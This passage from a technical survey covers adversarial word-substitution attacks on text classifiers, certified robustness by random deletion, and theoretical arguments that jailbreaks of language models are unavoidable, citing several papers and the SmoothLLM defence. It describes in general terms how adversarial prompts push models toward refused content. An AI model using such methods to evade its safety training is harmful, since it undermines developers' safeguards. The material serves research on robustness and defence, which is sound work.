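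Some of the changes may also alter the correct label. In the sentence "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the attack picks out "hard" and "resist", which carry the positive meaning. Liang and colleagues used an automatic score to check whether the meaning stayed similar, and in their human study they asked participants only which words seemed important.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on three classifiers across five datasets, which succeeded on 80% to 100% of texts for every combination of classifier and dataset. The attack keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of only the best one, and it can delete words as well as replace them. In news articles averaging 1,972 words, it changed 4.8% of the words, or roughly 95. Shorter texts needed a higher percentage.

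For the fact-checking dataset and the strongest classifier, the altered texts had an automatic score for preserved meaning of 0.84 out of 1. But when people read a sample of altered texts from that dataset, nearly all aimed at that classifier, they judged that only 7% kept their meaning, 63% had a different meaning and 30% made no sense. An attack success rate near 100% is therefore weak evidence that the classifier makes mistakes on texts whose correct label is unchanged.

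The effort can also be measured as the percentage of characters changed. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested language models that review scientific papers. TextFooler changed 7.6% of the characters in the sentences it altered, and BERT-Attack, another word-replacement method, changed 13.6% in the sentences it altered.

Text length alone does not determine how vulnerable a classifier is. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) ran TextFooler on 200 texts from each of several datasets. Film reviews from IMDB average 231 words and emails from SpamAssassin average 228, so the √n bound is practically the same for both. For a classifier trained on adversarial examples, the attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 10% on the reviews but only from 97% to 51% on the emails.

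A detector of AI-written text was even more robust. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a search that tried word replacements proposed by BERT and kept the one that lowered the detector's score most. For 49 of 50 texts, no replacement lowered the score enough to be worth making. This search can miss pairs of changes that work only together, but it should have found any single word that gave a text away. Replacing letters with look-alike characters worked on 41% of the texts, but converting the look-alikes back to ordinary letters reduced this to 2%.

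### Certificates by random deletion

An attack can show that some change to a text fools a classifier, but only a certificate can rule out every such change within a budget. Huang and colleagues obtain certificates with a form of randomised smoothing that classifies many randomly shortened copies of a text.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on texts with many words deleted at random.
2. To classify a text x, delete each of its words independently with probability q and classify what is left.
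3. Do this for 1,000 copies and output the most common label.
4. Use 4,000 copies to estimate p(x), the probability that a shortened copy gets this label. To allow for sampling error, use a lower confidence limit for p(x).
5. Find the largest number of edits after which this label must still have a probability above one half.

For the last step, let x̄ be x with r words replaced, and delete the same positions from both texts. With probability q^r, the deletions remove all r of the replaced words. The two shortened copies are then identical and get the same label. They can get different labels only in the remaining cases, which have total probability 1 − q^r. Therefore

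p(x̄) ≥ p(x) − 1 + q^r.

If p(x) = 0.99 and q = 0.9, the bound for six replacements is 0.99 − 1 + 0.531 = 0.521, which is above 0.5, so the label is certified. For seven replacements, the bound falls to 0.468, which is too low to certify it.

Similar reasoning covers the other edits. If the adversary inserts r words, random deletion removes all of them with probability q^r, so p(x̄) is at least q^r × p(x). This again allows six insertions but not seven. If the adversary deletes r words, p(x̄) is the probability that x gets the label given that random deletion has removed those words. This is at least 1 − (1 − p(x))/q^r, which stays above one half for up to 37 deletions. Mixed edits are no worse than replacements, so the certificate covers any six edits.

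Being more certain of the label does not help much. Even if p(x) is 1, q^r must exceed one half, which allows at most 6 replacements at q = 0.9, 13 at q = 0.95 and 68 at q = 0.99. Allowing more replacements requires deleting more of the text.

### Certified radii and text length

The certified radius is the largest number of edits a certificate covers. Its formula does not contain n, but a long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognisable. Deleting 90% of the words leaves about 23 in a 231-word review but only two in a 20-word message.

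AdaptDel therefore raises the deletion rate q with the text's length n. Above a minimum rate, it sets q = 1 − k/n, so that about k words survive regardless of length. The next table compares the average certified radius of four methods, with a misclassified text counted as radius 0. RanMASK masks 90% of the words and certifies only against word replacements, while CERT-ED deletes 90% of every text. AdaptDel+ tunes the number of surviving words separately for different ranges of length.

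| Dataset | Average words | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ | 1.163√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five ratings | 134 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 13 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 5.09 | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 | 18 |
| IMDB | 231 | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 | 18 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 4.83 | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 | 19 |

The emails have radii two to four times as large as the film reviews, although they are almost the same length on average. A few surviving words are often enough to identify spam, while a review's verdict may depend on particular words. The certificates also reduce accuracy. AdaptDel lowers it from 93.5% to 88.0% on IMDB and from 69.3% to 57.0% on Yelp, but only from 98.0% to 97.7% on SpamAssassin.

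Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, adapt the idea to large language models. They mask random words, fill the gaps with synonyms, and keep the largest cluster of copies with similar meanings. If s of the n words stay unmasked and the adversary replaces d words, their bound on the change in a label's probability is

γ × (1 − C(n−d,s)/C(n,s)).

The fraction C(n−d,s)/C(n,s) is the probability that every replaced word is masked, so it corresponds to q^r. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, describes how stable the meaning is after the gaps are filled. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, but the certificate is then valid only if that γ holds for every replacement the adversary could choose.

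The method also has a language model first select the most important words, and the radius counts changes to those words. A single edit to the full text can change several selected words at once if it alters the selection, so the radius does not translate directly into a number of edits to the full text.

Running a large model thousands of times for each text takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a faster test that they calibrate on a sample of inputs. In an experiment with images, certification took one run of the model instead of 1,950, plus 50 runs to choose the label. The faster test approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for the full certificate. Its guarantee holds only on average. At most 5% of future inputs should be approved even though an adversary has changed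 their prediction, but the test does not prove robustness for any individual input.

### Why certificates and the √n bound are compatible

The √n bound is consistent with these robustness certificates because it limits the average distance from a random string to a wrong answer, while a certificate shows that the prediction for one particular text stays the same.

The average radii in the table, about 1 to 12 edits, are also smaller than the 13 to 19 edits in the bound, but they could be larger. If 23 surviving words were always enough, the maximum radius of AdaptDel would grow as about 0.69n/23, or 3% of the text. For 2,000 words this is 60 edits, more than the 52 that the binary constant gives.

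Such a radius would still not contradict concentration. If a classifier splits all strings evenly between two labels, McDiarmid's inequality implies that at least 98% of strings are within 2.11√n replacements of a string with the other label. Certificates with a larger radius can therefore cover at most 2% of uniformly random strings. Readable texts make up far less than 2% of all strings, so the bound does not rule out such certificates for them.

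*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for any given transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), two strings of the same length with the same last token get nearly equal output probabilities if they differ in a small enough share of positions. Since √n is a vanishing share of n, √n replacements have almost no effect on the output when n is large enough, which seems to conflict with the √n bound.

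Both results can hold if the transformer's outputs on random strings are close to the decision boundary. Suppose both labels are common among long random strings with a given last token. By concentration, most of these strings can be turned into one with the other label by replacing on the order of √n tokens. The transformer's outputs on the two strings must then be almost the same, so a small change in the output is enough to change the label. A real review can get a confident prediction, and its label can be much harder to change.

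A large certified radius can force a classifier to make mistakes. If replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the correct label of a review, a classifier with a certified radius of 1 for that review is wrong about one of the two versions. Certificates are therefore most useful where a few edits cannot change the correct label, as with many spam emails.

### Claims about unavoidable adversarial prompts

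Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, make a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. No published theorem appears to derive their existence from concentration over token strings, although several reach similar conclusions in other ways.

The closest is a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable" by Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*. It uses an expanding region, but the region consists of possible outputs instead of prompts. For a given prompt, a model assigns a probability to each of n possible answers, and this list of probabilities is a point in a geometric space called a simplex. The harmful zone contains the points at which harmful answers have a total probability of at least a small threshold. If an adversary can move the model's point by up to ε towards this zone, the probability of a jailbreak is at least

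1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n−1))).

Here *a* increases with the number of harmful answers. The factor γ_s measures how concentrated the models' outputs are, relative to a uniform distribution, in the part of the safe zone from which the adversary cannot push them into the harmful zone. The probability is over a random choice of model, with the original prompt fixed.

The theorem of Su and colleagues needs strong assumptions. The topic of a prompt must determine which answers are possible, whatever the wording, and safety training must leave the harmful answers possible. The adversary must also be able to find wording that moves the output by ε. To get a theorem about token strings, one would have to prove this last assumption and determine how many tokens must change. The guarantee also becomes empty if safety training puts the outputs deep inside the safe zone, because γ_s is then very large.

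*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) builds an adversarial prompt sentence by sentence. The proof compares the text's probability under two distributions, one of which represents unwanted behaviour. If the distributions are distinguishable enough, each new sentence can raise the log of the ratio between the two probabilities by at least β. A prompt of (1/β) × ln(1/ε) sentences then makes the text at most ε times as probable under one distribution as under the other. For β = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this takes about ten sentences. The proof bounds the prompt's length but not its distance from a harmless prompt.

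*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) gives a simpler argument that if one adversarial prompt exists, infinitely many do. If there were finitely many, one would be the longest, but adding a harmless sentence that the model ignores would give a longer one. This assumes that such a sentence never spoils the attack and that prompts can have any length. The argument doesn't show how common adversarial prompts are or how close they are to ordinary ones.

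A concentration theorem for prompts would need a spread-out distribution and a set of jailbreaks whose measure is not too small. Independent random tokens meet the first condition. If 1% of random 250-token strings were jailbreaks, 99% of all such strings could be turned into a jailbreak by replacing at most about 48 tokens. But almost all of these strings would be gibberish, so the result would not apply to the requests people write.

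*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses Hamming distance in a guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt. The guarantee covers attacks that add a string of characters to the end of a request. It assumes that the attack fails whenever at least k of those characters change, so it does not cover a string that still works after k or more changes.
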